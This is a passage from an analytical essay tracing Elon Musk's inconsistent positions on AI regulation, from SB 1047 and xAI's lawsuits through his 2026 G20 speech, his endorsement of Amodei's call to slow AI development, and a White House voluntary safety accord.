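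The Colorado suit is awkward for Musk because some of its arguments would also have worked against SB 1047. That bill applied to developers outside California, required them to use reasonable care, and could have forced them to change what their models would say about weapons. If building a model is protected expression, a safety law needs a strong justification too. A court might well accept preventing mass deaths as a strong enough justification but reject preventing biased hiring. Musk could therefore support SB 1047 and oppose the Colorado law without contradiction, although his company's arguments weakened the legal position of both.

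The EU signature and the two lawsuits mainly suggest that Musk preferred some rules to others. This fits his argument, made since 2018, that the danger to humanity came from superintelligence, not from the ordinary uses of AI. He also had commercial reasons for the preference, because copyright and data rules expose xAI to claims from people whose work it used, and the two explanations are hard to separate here.

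SB 53 would better distinguish between them, since it deals with catastrophic risks and is weaker than the bill Musk endorsed. Neither of xAI's lawsuits challenged it. It is unclear whether Musk or xAI took a position on it before it passed, so it is not evidence for or against him.

### Musk's support for a slowdown in 2026

Musk's statements about AI changed direction more than once after he endorsed SB 1047. In 2025 he led the federal cost-cutting project DOGE (Tangermann, 2026, *Suddenly, as His Empire Crumbles*). In August 2026 he reportedly told staff at Cursor, a coding software company SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably become impossible to control and that SpaceX therefore had to build it first.

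Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, repeated these remarks from The Information and called them nonsense, because being first doesn't help if everyone loses control anyway. The remarks make more sense if superintelligence is, as Musk has suggested, like a child whose values a parent can shape before it grows up. But being first would then help only if SpaceX instilled better values than its rivals, and xAI's safety record gives little reason to expect that.

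On September 1 Musk spoke by video to G20 technology ministers in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, an event covered by ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial talks spotlight AI, data centers* (2026). He argued that governments should allow new technology and regulate it if problems appear, according to 정's Korean-language report *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (2026). In 2017 he had told the governors that this kind of reactive regulation would come too late for AI.

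He may have meant technology in general, since he was criticizing the European Union and defending start-ups. But InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект і робототехніка* (2026) reported that in the same speech he predicted AI would manage almost any task that does not involve moving physical things within 12 to 18 months. If he expects that, he has less reason to wait for problems than he had in 2017.

Eleven days later Musk seemed to take the opposite position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could catch up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote, "Dario is right." Berkowitz added that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. Berkowitz overlooked Musk's signature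 on the 2023 pause letter, though that call came mostly from outside the leading laboratories.

Amodei had proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, and Anthropic committed to this at once. Altman promised to do the same. Musk's three-word reply contained no such promise, though three words are a small basis for judging a policy. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, argued that Musk gave up nothing by replying this way, and noted that neither he nor Altman had defended the idea in the days after President Trump rejected it.

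On September 29, Musk joined Trump and the heads of other AI companies in signing a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies would strengthen their internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and set up a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding." It resembled parts of SB 1047 but had no penalties. It did not require any company to slow down, and some companies already did much of what it asked.

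The charge that Musk wanted others to stop while he caught up also applies to September 2026. His AI business was struggling to keep up. It had become SpaceXAI and was due to be renamed SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* (Constantin, 2026). In November, he reportedly renamed its engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (*Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, International Business Times UK, 2026). SpaceX was by then renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. A slowdown might help its models catch up, but it could also reduce what those customers pay for computing. Musk's commercial interest was therefore mixed and cannot by itself explain the endorsement.

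Inconsistency explains the G20 speech and the post eleven days later better than a change of mind about regulation in general, which would explain only the speech. This holds unless Musk distinguished ordinary technology from frontier models more sharply than reports of the speech suggest.

On November 30, Amodei called for a law granting powers to block dangerous training, Altman proposed shared limits on superintelligence, and Hassabis endorsed Burnham's call for a global pact. VandeHei and Allen write in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) that Musk had "backed the direction" in September, but they do not list him among the leaders who spoke that day.
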